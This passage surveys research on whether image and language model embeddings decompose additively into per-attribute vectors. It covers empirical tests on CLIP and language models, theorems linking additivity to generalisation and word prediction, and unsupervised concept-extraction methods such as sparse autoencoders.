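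The angles fit the additive account better than the R² does. In the trained encoders, the average absolute cosine between directions for different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12, or about 84 degrees. In the untrained network it was 0.32, or about 71 degrees. Random directions in spaces of this size would average 0.02 to 0.04, so the trained encoders' directions are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular across attributes. Within attributes, the trained encoders' similarity was 0.53 to 0.55. The untrained network also had higher similarity within attributes than between them, as expected if arithmetic accounts for part of the difference.

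Uselis and colleagues also ran a test on ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with an adjective and a noun, often in unusual combinations. They kept the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns. This left 3,243 images for 6,400 possible pairs, too few for simple averages to be reliable, so they fitted the value vectors by least squares. As probes, they used the embeddings of captions such as "A picture of [noun]".

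In one CLIP model, the average cosine was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives. In the untrained network, it was 0.49 both within and between the two groups. The difference between trained and untrained networks is even larger here than in the main survey, but the difference between within-group and between-group cosines almost disappears. With 80 unordered values, centring does little to align the vectors. The large within-between gap in the main survey probably comes largely from attributes with few values, or with naturally ordered values, such as position.

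The fit also varied widely between images. For a SigLIP 2 model, the best-fitting ImageNet-AO images scored above 0.75 and the worst generally scored below 0.10. A few of the worst seem to be mislabelled, such as an orangutan labelled as a gorilla, but the model classified some of the others correctly even though their embeddings were not additive. On PUG-Animal, the best-fitting images tended to be clean scenes where the animal was easy to see.

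### Does a better fit mean better generalisation?

In all three datasets, encoders with a higher projected R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The pattern held when Uselis and colleagues varied the share of combinations used to train the probes from 0.1% to 99.9%, and when they used caption embeddings as probes on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO. They prove that, under idealised training conditions, perfect generalisation requires additive embeddings with right angles between attributes. The correlation is consistent with that theorem, but it is much weaker evidence than a direct test would provide.

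One reason is that a third factor could produce both scores. Suppose an encoder barely represents an animal's texture. Texture probes will do badly on new combinations, and the variation along their directions will come mostly from other sources, which lowers the projected R². A better encoder would improve both scores because it represents texture more strongly. Using caption embeddings as probes rules out overfitted probes as the cause, but not this explanation, because the same probes still determine both scores.

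The 28 encoders are also far from independent, because many belong to the same family. They differ in size, training data and training method all at once. A more convincing experiment would make one encoder more additive while keeping the strength of each attribute the same, and check whether generalisation improves.

The results show that good generalisation doesn't require an exact sum. The correlation flattens where accuracy approaches its maximum, especially on dSprites and MPI3D, even though no encoder comes close to an R² of 1. Uselis and colleagues also constructed embeddings with R² values as low as 0.32 that linear classifiers label perfectly. A good fit doesn't guarantee good performance either, as Andreas's communication games showed.

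### Earlier tests on CLIP

Before anyone measured R² across many encoders, the evidence came mainly from tasks in which researchers replaced CLIP's embeddings with sums of vectors. Trager and colleagues classified photographs in MIT-States and shoes in the UT Zappos dataset by adjective and noun. The usual method compares an image with one caption for each adjective-noun pair, such as "an image of a [adjective] [noun]". They compared this method with two others that use one vector for each adjective and one for each noun, which reduces the number of vectors for MIT-States from 28,175 to 360.

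| Vectors compared with each image | Correct pair, MIT-States | Correct pair, UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per pair | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Separate captions for adjective and noun | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Value vectors averaged from the pair captions | 11.5% | 10.8% |

If the pair captions had exactly additive embeddings, the first and third methods would always choose the same pair. Their accuracies differ, so the embeddings are not exactly additive. Discarding the non-additive remainder raised accuracy on MIT-States, perhaps because averaging reduces the effect of oddities in individual captions, but lowered it by 1.6 percentage points on UT Zappos. The value vectors did better than separate captions on both datasets, which supports the idea that the vector for "red" in a sum need not be the embedding of the word "red". But even the best method was wrong almost nine times out of ten, so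 these results can't show a close fit.

Trager and colleagues also used averages to remove unwanted associations. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they classified hair as blond or dark after averaging the embeddings of the male and female versions of each caption. The lowest accuracy for any group rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%. In Waterbirds, where the background misleads classifiers about the type of bird, the lowest group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, although a more specialised method reached 68.8%.

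Their image search experiment tests the difference rule more directly. The task was to find a photograph of one particular item of clothing in a described setting, given five example images of the item. They took the embedding of a caption about "a shirt", added the mean image embedding of the particular shirt and subtracted the mean for shirts in general. This should work only if the step from "a shirt" to "this shirt" is about the same in every setting. The search scored 37.0 (the average of 100 divided by the rank of the correct image), compared with 28.4 for a method that trains a new word for each item and 17.6 for the caption alone. Without subtracting the mean for shirts, the score fell to 22.1.

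Some of the additive structure in captions may come from their wording, since "a red car" and "a red house" share a word. Trager and colleagues therefore plotted the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which don't share words in this way. The plot still had roughly parallel edges, but six words are a very small sample.

Rajendran and colleagues showed on 3d-Shapes that a linear map can recover shape from CLIP embeddings. Their test did not show that the embeddings are additive, and they do not present the result as an explanation of how CLIP works.

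Stein and colleagues came closer to testing combinations by predicting each one from the scores for its parts. They tried this on the coloured shapes, where averages of labelled embeddings did perfectly, on birds in three colours and three sizes, and on true and false statements about three topics.

| Concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled embeddings | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
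| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The numbers are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. (The paper's text gives the highest result for coloured shapes as 0.971, but its table gives 1.000.) The result is perfect for simple computer-drawn objects and much worse for statements, where the labelled averages beat random vectors by only 0.16. This test, like the classifiers in the later survey, requires only that the scores separate the combinations, so even a perfect result doesn't establish that the embeddings are sums.

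For the coloured shapes, the colour vectors were roughly at right angles to the shape vectors, but not to each other. As in the later survey, centring partly explains why vectors within an attribute aren't at right angles, because three non-zero vectors that sum to zero can't all be at right angles to each other.

### Language models

Few studies have yet directly tested additivity in the hidden states of language models, the representations inside their layers. Several related studies test the embeddings of whole sentences or words. They mainly show that a high cosine similarity between a sum and the real embedding is little evidence of additivity without a baseline.

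*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* used 2,458 sentences from dialogues, such as requests for a film at a certain cinema. Each sentence had three or four of 47 labels, such as "location" and "genre". The researchers averaged the sentence embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of labels. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each label to the remaining averages, and predicted the missing average by summing the vectors for its labels. As a baseline, they repeated this with the labels shuffled.

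| Model | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Correct combination in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 training steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 55% |
| BERT, 2 million training steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 48% |

An untrained network has the highest cosine, but the labels make no difference to it. All its embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so any average of them is a good prediction. In the first three models, the correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction more than half the time, compared with 4% to 5% for shuffled labels, so these embeddings have some additive structure. But the untrained BERT also reached 44%, probably because sentences with the same labels share words.

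The researchers conclude that additivity grows during training and declines in the last layer of SBERT, but comparison with shuffled labels suggests the opposite in both cases. In BERT, the advantage of real over shuffled labels fell from 0.107 after 20,000 steps to 0.044 after 2 million. In the last layer of SBERT, the cosine for real labels fell from 0.941 to 0.776, but the cosine for shuffled labels fell much further, so the advantage grew from 0.11 to 0.29.

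*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore", with the sum of the embeddings of their two parts. The average cosine was 0.852 for an embedding model from Google, 0.854 for one from Mistral and 0.609 for one from OpenAI. BERT's average was 0.891, but its embeddings of random pairs of compounds were almost as similar to each other. Fitting a linear map to the two parts raised the averages to 0.922 for the Google model, 0.914 for Mistral's and 0.767 for OpenAI's. A small neural network did worse than the linear map on all three, so there was no sign that a more complicated rule would fit better.

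The Mistral model scored about the same on invented compounds such as "zoodough" (0.862), so the pattern extends to new words. Nagar and colleagues take this as evidence that additivity comes from the architecture and not from training, but the result cannot show this because the model was fully trained. Separating the two explanations would require testing an untrained copy.

Models can also differ in how they form the sum. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) added the vectors for fragments of a word and compared the result with the vector for the whole word. In the Aya and Gemma 2 models, the sum aligned with the whole word's vector even when the fragments were processed separately. In Llama models, it did so only when they were processed together. Each fragment's vector may then already contain information about the other, so the Llama result is weaker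 evidence that the parts have fixed vectors.

Inside the network, the fit appears to get worse after the first layer. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) split the hidden state for each word into a part for the individual word, a part for its class and an interaction between the two. It first divided each dimension by its standard deviation so that a few dimensions with very large values would not dominate the result. The interaction was between 0.0009 and 0.0088 at the input layer and later rose to between 0.0455 and 0.2449. One would expect this if the model starts with a fixed vector for each word and then adjusts it to the context.

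Small models trained on artificial data can fit the additive account much more closely. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), the data came from several independent hidden processes, so the researchers knew which factors the network should track. During training, the network developed a separate subspace for each factor, at right angles to the others. Natural text doesn't come with a list of independent factors, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

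Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, show what can be lost when we keep only the additive part. Their prompts give the months in which a conference starts and ends, and ask when an equally long period starting in a third month would end. If the conference runs from January to March and the new period starts in May, the answer is July. They used all 1,728 combinations of three months and split the hidden state at the end of each prompt into a mean, a value vector for each of the three months, and interaction terms. The mean and value vectors are the same averages as in Trager and colleagues' decomposition, and the interaction terms split up its remainder.

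The value vectors can't contain the answer. If we fix the first month and let the other two vary, every answer occurs equally often, so the average for January contains no information about which answer is right. The same is true of the other two months. The answer must therefore be in the interaction between all three. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing this interaction at any layer from about the 18th onwards sharply reduced accuracy. Keeping only the mean and this interaction, which removes all the value vectors, made the model more accurate than the unmodified version. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and found consistent results.

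In the later layers, however, the interaction depended mostly on the answer, and replacing the average interaction vector for one answer with that for another shifted the model's prediction accordingly. If we list "answer" as an attribute alongside the three months, its value vectors account for much of the apparent failure of additivity. A low additive score may therefore mean that the model combines the listed attributes into a new one and represents it with a separate direction.

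## Why would training produce additive structure?

Researchers have offered two kinds of explanation. Some start from generalization, arguing that an encoder's representations must be additive if classifiers trained on a few combinations of attributes are to work on all the others. Others start from the training objective and try to show that a network's representations become additive as it learns to predict words.

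### What generalisation requires

Uselis and colleagues consider an encoder that has finished training and stays fixed. Someone then trains a linear classifier for each attribute, using the representations of only some combinations. They ask for three things:

- Divisibility: the classifiers assign some region of the latent space to every combination of values. If no point counts as both blue and a sphere, they can never recognise a blue sphere.
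- Transferability: whichever permitted training set we use, the classifiers label every combination correctly, including those they haven't seen.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers attributes with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. With k attributes there are 2^k combinations. The permitted training sets can be either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. In either case, if the three conditions hold, the representations are exactly additive, and the step that changes one attribute is at right angles to the step that changes any other.

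The theorem relies on a known fact about gradient descent. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, the classifier's direction converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. If each class is taken to include all the points between its members, this boundary cuts the shortest line between the two classes in half at right angles. The examples on the edge of the gap are called support vectors.

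This can go wrong even when a perfect classifier exists. In the encoder (r, s, rs), let r be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for large and −1 for small. The weights (1, 0, 0) classify colour without error. But if we train on the large red, small red and large blue objects, the maximum-margin weights are proportional to (2, −1, 1). They give both red objects a score of 2 and the large blue object −4, so the threshold is −1. The small blue object scores 0, so the classifier labels it red.

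Additivity alone is not enough either. In the earlier example, the additive vectors were (4, 0.5) for the red cube, (2, 1.5) for the blue cube, (2, 4.5) for the blue sphere and (4, 3.5) for the red sphere. If we train on the first three, the shortest line between the colours runs from the red cube to the blue cube. The classifier then labels a point red if twice its first coordinate minus its second is above 5. The red sphere gets 4.5, so the classifier wrongly labels it blue. This happens because the colour step, (2, −1), is not at right angles to the shape step, (0, 3).

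### The proof for two attributes

With two attributes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations as a training set. We scale each classifier so that its support vectors score 1 on one side and −1 on the other. By stability, every permitted training set gives the same classifier.

Suppose we train on the two cubes and the red sphere. The red sphere is the only sphere, so it must be a support vector, and it scores exactly 1 for shape. If we train on the blue sphere instead of the red one, the blue sphere scores 1 for the same reason. Since the classifier is the same both times, both spheres score 1, and by the same argument both cubes score −1. Similarly, red objects score 1 for colour and blue objects score −1.

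The shortest line from the red sphere to the cubes ends at the red cube, at the blue cube or somewhere between them. In the training set where the red cube is the only cube, the shortest line from it to the spheres ends at one of the spheres or between them. Both lines cross the same gap at right angles to the same boundary, so they are equal in length and opposite in direction. Each line starts at a red object, so moving along it can only lower the colour score or leave it unchanged. If one line lowered the score, the opposite line would raise it, so neither changes it, and each line must end at the other red object.

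The step from the red cube to the red sphere is therefore exactly as long as the gap is wide. The same argument gives the same step for the blue objects, so the vectors pass the difference test for additivity. The step also leaves the colour score unchanged, so it is at right angles to the colour weights. Those weights point along the colour step, so the four vectors form a rectangle.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. If the representations are additive and have these right angles, every permitted training set gives the same correct classifiers. For example, the combinations form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in colour, so a training set with more than 2^(k−1) combinations contains both members of at least one pair. By Pythagoras' theorem, no red point is closer to a blue point than the members of such a pair are to each other, so the shortest line between the two classes is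 always the colour step.

### How many dimensions it takes

Six attributes with ten values each make a million combinations. An additive encoder needs only 60 value vectors to represent them, and 55 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine these vectors, apart from constant shifts between attributes that cancel when the vectors are added.

Uselis and colleagues prove that linear classifiers for k attributes need at least k dimensions, however many values each attribute has. With two values per attribute, each classifier is a flat boundary, and the k boundaries must create a separate region for each of the 2^k combinations of values. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few for the eight combinations of three attributes.

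Six dimensions are enough to represent the million combinations if each coordinate stores one attribute's value as a number from 1 to 10. For a coordinate t, we can give value j the score 2jt − j², which is highest when j = t. At t = 7, the correct value scores 49, only 1 more than values 6 and 8.

The stricter probes described earlier, with one fixed score for the correct value and another for every wrong value, need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for n values per attribute, or 55 here. There are 60 scores for each object, but the ten scores for an attribute always have the same total. Once we know all ten for one attribute, nine are enough for each of the others, which leaves 10 + 5 × 9 = 55 that can vary independently. (The proof excludes the special case where the total is zero.)

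Uselis and colleagues also tested how many dimensions training uses in practice. They gave every combination its own vector and optimised the vectors and classifiers together from random starting points. Reaching 99% accuracy took about k dimensions with ordinary cross-entropy. It took about 2k with a separate yes-or-no question for each value, which is closer to how SigLIP is trained.

In most of these runs, the additive part explained at least 70% of the variation. That is impressive for large grids, but not for the smallest ones, where random vectors score almost as well. The vectors for different attributes also became closer to perpendicular as the number of attributes grew. Since each combination had its own vector, these runs could not test generalisation to new combinations. They suggest that the classification loss favours additive vectors even when nothing rewards generalisation.

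### How realistic the premises are

Stability is the most demanding premise, because even two classifiers that give the same picture a 97% and a 96% probability of being a cat violate it. Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation and leave approximate stability to future work.

The exact result does not hold without stability. If we move one corner of the rectangle slightly, classifiers trained on any three corners still label the fourth correctly, but the vectors are no longer additive. A bound on how far from additive an encoder can be when its classifiers are nearly stable would be more useful, but the theorem doesn't provide one. Without one, it is hard to say whether the partial fit measured in real encoders counts for or against the theory.

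A different kind of limitation is that the theorem treats the encoder as fixed. In practice, a company trains an encoder once, on one dataset, and the theorem covers only the classifiers people later train on top of it. The theorem describes what an encoder must look like to generalise but doesn't explain why training would produce such an encoder, so a trained encoder could fail to generalise.

The theorem also assumes a single representation for each combination of values, but photographs of red cubes differ in many ways. It covers only two-valued attributes, while the survey of real encoders included an attribute with 68 values. Uselis and colleagues call their test a natural extension of the two-valued structure, but they have not proved that the extended structure is necessary for attributes with more than two values.

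### Word vectors and co-occurrence

The simplest explanation that starts from the training objective concerns word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which are learned from how often words appear near each other. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) treat each word as a list of two-valued attributes, such as masculine or feminine and royal or common. Their model multiplies one factor per attribute to get the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the words share a value for that attribute and 1 − s if they don't, where s is the strength of the attribute.

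Suppose s is 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for royalty. Next to a masculine royal word such as "duke", the ratio is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 for "king", 1.2 for "queen", 0.6 for "man" and 0.4 for "woman". The ratio is 1.5 times as large for "king" as for "queen", and also 1.5 times as large for "man" as for "woman". Logarithms turn these equal proportions into equal differences, and the same happens next to every other word. Korchinski and colleagues prove that vectors built from the logarithms satisfy such analogies exactly. These vectors need at most one more dimension than there are attributes.

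Vectors built from the raw ratios are less reliable because their extra dimensions come to represent products of attributes. In tests on Wikipedia, vectors built from logarithms solved more analogies, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

The model also explains why analogies still work when researchers delete every co-occurrence of paired words such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Each vector depends on how a word co-occurs with the entire vocabulary, so one missing entry per word has little effect. Analogies also don't require every combination of attributes to exist as a word. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they still worked well when Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise.

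The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses hierarchies by assuming that two words' average co-occurrence depends on their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Adding dimensions to the vectors then captures progressively finer structure.

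### Next-word prediction and gradient descent

Language models predict the next word from a whole context, so a table of word pairs is not enough to explain them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each word corresponds to a list of two-valued concepts. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". As in Park, Choe and Veitch's work, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are ⟨z, γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩.

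If concepts are independent, the log-odds of female over male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. The differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) then have the same inner product with the representation of each of these contexts, so they are equal within the space that these representations span. This is close to the conditional independence theorem for captions, with contexts in place of images.

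Real concepts are not independent, so Jiang and colleagues also give an explanation that doesn't require independence. Some contexts rule out one value of a concept. After a context that fixes the gender as female, "king" should have probability zero, and so should "queen" after a male context. A model can only approach zero, by making the inner product of the context's embedding with γ(queen) − γ(king) increasingly positive after female contexts and increasingly negative after male ones. This amounts to a classification problem in which the difference between the word vectors acts as the weights.

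The fact about maximum margins therefore applies here. In a simplified problem with one fixed female context and one fixed male context, gradient descent turns the word difference towards the maximum-margin direction. That direction depends only on the two contexts, so γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) end up parallel. If training also adjusts the contexts, and all the vectors start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, the difference between the contexts converges to the same direction.

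Parallel differences are a weaker property than additivity, because their lengths may vary. But the two properties coincide for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" if the two gender differences are parallel to each other, the two royalty differences are parallel to each other, and the gender and royalty directions are not the same. The four vectors then form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are equal in length, so the vectors are additive.

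The proof covers only part of what a language model learns. When contexts always fix the same two concepts together, training can tie their directions to each other, and Jiang and colleagues note that separating them takes a wider variety of contexts. In simulations with three to seven concepts and every possible context, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though the dependencies between concepts were random, and the pattern persisted when some contexts were left out.

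A test in LLaMA-2 compared sentences with their translations. The average difference between the representations of French and Spanish sentences aligned better with word-pair vectors for related language concepts than with those for unrelated concepts. The cosines were lower than in the simulations, so the theory accounts for a tendency toward alignment in real models, but not a close match.

### Representations as log-probabilities of concepts

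Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, set aside how training proceeds and ask what representation a model must have once it predicts perfectly. For a word y and a reference word y₀,

⟨z, γ(y) − γ(y₀)⟩ = ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x),

where x is the context. Suppose we can choose as many words as z has dimensions so that no difference γ(y) − γ(y₀) is a weighted sum of the others. We can then solve these equations for z, so z is a linear function of the log-odds of the chosen words. This step is exact and involves no concepts.

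To bring in concepts, let c stand for a complete list of concept values, and suppose that the context affects the next word only through c. Bayes' rule then gives, for every c,

ln p(y | x) = ln p(c | x) + ln p(y | c) − ln p(c | x, y).

We can average this equation over all c with weights p(c | y), which don't depend on the context. The first term becomes a weighted sum of log-posteriors, which are the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context. The second becomes a constant for each word, and the third is an error. If the error is negligible, z is a linear function of the log-posteriors plus a constant.

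Liu and colleagues show that the error is small if the context and next word almost determine the concepts, and if the chosen words all suggest almost the same concepts. They also need a limit on how much swapping one chosen word for another can change the log-probability of any list of concepts. It is hard to see how "king" and "banana" could suggest almost the same concepts, and a large model needs thousands of words that all do. The weights on the log-posteriors also come from the differences between what these words suggest. If those differences are small, the part of z that represents concepts shrinks along with the error, so the error could still be large relative to that part.

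If the approximation holds, it explains several linear phenomena. When two contexts differ only in a two-valued concept, their representations differ along that concept's direction. Adding this direction to z changes the concept's probability, and a linear probe can recover that probability by inverting the mapping. The matrix of probe weights should therefore be an inverse of the matrix of concept directions, the same relationship that holds between reading and steering directions.

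Liu and colleagues tested this with the 27 word-pair concepts that Park, Choe and Veitch used. In LLaMA and Pythia models, the product of the two tables was close to the identity matrix. But they trained the probes on the same word pairs they used to calculate the directions, and scaled both probes and directions to length 1. Any model whose concept directions are nearly at right angles could give a similar result, so the test is stronger evidence for linear concepts than for log-posteriors.

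This version has one log-posterior for every complete list of concept values, or a million for six concepts with ten values. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, reduce this to one for each value of each concept, 60 in all:

z ≈ A₁ ln p(c₁ | x) + A₂ ln p(c₂ | x) + … + b,

where ln p(c₁ | x) is the list of log-posteriors for the values of concept 1. This resembles an additive decomposition, with one term per concept. It also requires independent differences between word vectors and similar concepts across words. In addition, the context alone must almost determine every concept.

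Many contexts fail this last requirement. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the type of context that Jiang and colleagues use, doesn't determine the ruler's gender. If a context did determine the value of every concept, the log-posteriors of the excluded values would go to minus infinity, so the approximation describes a limit that no finite representation reaches. Even where the approximation holds, we can't use it to identify the separate terms, because many different mixtures produce the same z.

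### Where the explanations differ

The explanations from word prediction all depend on logarithms. Concepts that contribute separate factors to a probability contribute separate terms to its logarithm, and the inner products in these models represent logarithms. None of this depends on a particular architecture. The theorem about generalisation uses the same maximum-margin argument as Jiang and colleagues' account, but it doesn't involve independent concepts.

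These accounts make different predictions about angles. Uselis and colleagues' theorem requires right angles between all attributes, even those that usually occur together. Jiang and colleagues prove right angles only for unrelated concepts whose word and context directions match, although related concepts were also nearly at right angles in their simulations. The log-posterior results do not restrict the angles, since A can be any suitable matrix. Measuring an encoder's angles for pairs of attributes with different degrees of correlation would help distinguish these accounts.

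Another difference is that under exact stability, a classifier gives every red object the same score, whereas if representations are log-posteriors, the score should depend on how strongly the input indicates red. An ambiguous input should then get a less extreme score than a clear one. A value vector would have a fixed length only among equally clear inputs, and some of the measured departure from additivity could reflect differences in certainty.

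Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent also pushes reading and steering directions together, whereas the log-posterior account requires only that they be inverses. In the comparisons by Sadeghi and Becker, the directions that worked best for probing differed from those that worked best for steering, which fits the weaker requirement better. However, those comparisons used intermediate layers, and these theories describe only the final layer.

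Word prediction can't be the whole explanation, because DINO encoders, which learn without text, fit the additive account about as well as CLIP encoders do. The theorem about generalisation applies to both, but it doesn't explain how training, including training on images alone, favours additive vectors.

Explanations based on word prediction better account for which attributes should add up, because they concern the concepts that matter for the next word, which may differ from the attributes of the input. This fits the conference example studied by Arora and colleagues, in which the information needed from the model's later layers depended mostly on the answer rather than on any single month in the prompt.

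## Can atomic directions be found without labels?

Most methods for finding a concept's vector require knowing the concept in advance. Researchers average the embeddings of images labelled "red", pair "king" with "queen", or train a probe on labelled examples. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a large model, so these methods miss any concept that nobody thought to label. Unsupervised methods search the embeddings alone for directions that might represent concepts.

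Most methods for finding atomic directions without labels look for a dictionary, which is a list of vectors d₁, d₂, d₃, … such that every embedding is close to a weighted sum c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …. The dictionary is the same for all inputs, while the weights differ from one input to the next. A good fit is little evidence that the dictionary is right, because we can replace d₁ and d₂ with d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ and adjust the weights so that every sum stays the same. Each method therefore adds a restriction. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) writes the common methods as one fitting problem and shows that they differ only in this restriction.

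### What each method assumes

Suppose the embeddings of four objects are the corners of a square: red sphere (1, 1), red cube (1, −1), blue sphere (−1, 1) and blue cube (−1, −1). Colour is the horizontal coordinate and shape is the vertical one.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. It finds the concepts' directions if these are at right angles and the embeddings vary by a different amount along each. The corners of the square vary equally in every direction, so the diagonal (1, 1) is as good a first component as the colour direction. This diagonal gives the red sphere a high value, the blue cube a low value and the other two objects zero, so it matches neither colour nor shape.

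Clustering gives each embedding a weight of 1 on a single vector, the centre of its cluster. With four clusters, the centres are the four corners, so each "concept" is a combination such as "red sphere". With two clusters, it separates the colours or the shapes, but not both.

Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in the weights or the dictionary, so parts can be added but never subtracted. Embeddings often have negative entries, so a common variant restricts only the weights. On the square, this variant could find separate vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere. But the four corners also form a valid dictionary, and the method favours neither.

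Sparse autoencoders assume that each input contains only a few concepts out of a very large number. They usually have more dictionary vectors than the latent space has dimensions, which makes sense only if the network also has more concepts than dimensions.

### More concepts than dimensions

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. The concepts then interfere with each other, but the interference stays manageable as long as few of them occur together.

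Suppose a perfectly additive two-dimensional encoder adds (0.6, 0.8) when a photograph shows fur, (0, 1) when it shows snow, and (1, 0) when it shows water. If no photograph shows all three, every combination has its own point, so the embedding determines what the photograph shows. But no linear probe detects fur in every case. The point for fur alone lies inside the square whose corners are the points for an empty scene, snow, water, and snow with water. Any straight line with all four corners on one side also has the point for fur alone on that side.

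A probe trained on only some combinations of concepts can classify those correctly and still fail on a new one. Suppose we train a fur probe on fur with snow, at (0.6, 1.8), and snow with water, at (1, 1). The maximum-margin probe multiplies the first coordinate by −0.4 and the second by 0.8, and predicts fur if the total is above 0.8. The totals are 1.2 and 0.4, so it gets both right. An otter in a river has fur and water, at (1.6, 0.8), but its total is 0, so the probe misses the fur.

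Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe this as the difference between representing concepts linearly and making them linearly accessible. In their example, a model has a million concepts, 100 of them present at a time. Recovering the concepts would take about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical language model has 4,096. Both estimates are rough because the paper sets the unknown constants in the underlying formulas to 1.

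A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do the nonlinear recovery in one step. Its encoder takes the inner product of z with each feature's reading direction, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero (some versions keep only the largest few). The resulting number is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's dictionary vector, which is separate from its reading direction, and sums the results. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and z, usually with a penalty on the activations.

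When two explanations fit a point equally well, a sparse autoencoder favours the one with fewer features. If concepts vary in strength, the point (0.6, 0.8) could be fur alone or a mixture of water at 0.6 and snow at 0.8. The autoencoder favours fur because it takes one feature instead of two. If snow and water often occur together in that proportion, the autoencoder mistakenly learns their combination as a single concept.

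### Clustering one attribute at a time

Stein and colleagues designed Compositional Concept Extraction to find whole attributes instead of individual vectors. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random subspace and project every embedding onto it.
2. Sort the projected embeddings into clusters by their direction.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and turn the subspace slightly, so that each cluster becomes tighter and further from the others. An extra term keeps the cluster centres close to the centres of the same groups in the full latent space.
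4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, then record the cluster centres as the values of one attribute.
5. Remove the subspace from every embedding and start again with what remains.

On the square, the method could find red and blue along the horizontal axis, remove that axis, and then find cubes and spheres along the vertical one. Unlike ordinary clustering, it doesn't have to treat "red sphere" as a basic unit. It also lets the values of one attribute lie at any angle to each other, which principal component analysis does not. The user has to choose the number of attributes, the number of values for each and the dimension of the subspaces.

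Step 5 makes the subspaces of different attributes perpendicular, even if they are not perpendicular in the encoder. In the earlier example of additive vectors, the first coordinate separates the colours. After we remove it, the cubes are at 0.5 and 1.5 and the spheres at 3.5 and 4.5, so colour still shifts the points within each shape. Projection onto the atom (1, 2) depends only on shape, but this atom is not perpendicular to the colour axis, so the method can't find it after removing that axis.

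Stein and colleagues tested the method on the same coloured shapes (from the CLEVR dataset), birds (from CUB) and statements that were used to compute the labelled averages. They compared the method's vectors with those averages, then repeated the test of predicting combinations. The table gives the cosine similarity for the comparison and the mean average precision for the prediction test.

| Method | Similarity: shapes | Similarity: birds | Similarity: statements | Prediction: shapes | Prediction: birds | Prediction: statements |
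|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | – | – | – | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Compositional Concept Extraction | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 0.661 | 0.686 | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Clustering | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.648 | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Principal components | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.459 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |

On the coloured shapes, the method recovered the labelled concepts almost exactly. It also came closest to them on the other two datasets, but this didn't help it predict combinations. Three baselines did slightly better on birds and one did on statements, although most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. On birds, all the methods did far worse than the labelled concepts.

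Principal components predicted combinations of shapes and colours almost perfectly, although their similarity to the labelled averages was only 0.580. A vector can separate red objects from the rest without pointing along the difference between the two groups' averages, just as the direction used to read a concept can differ from the one used to steer it. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the value vectors.

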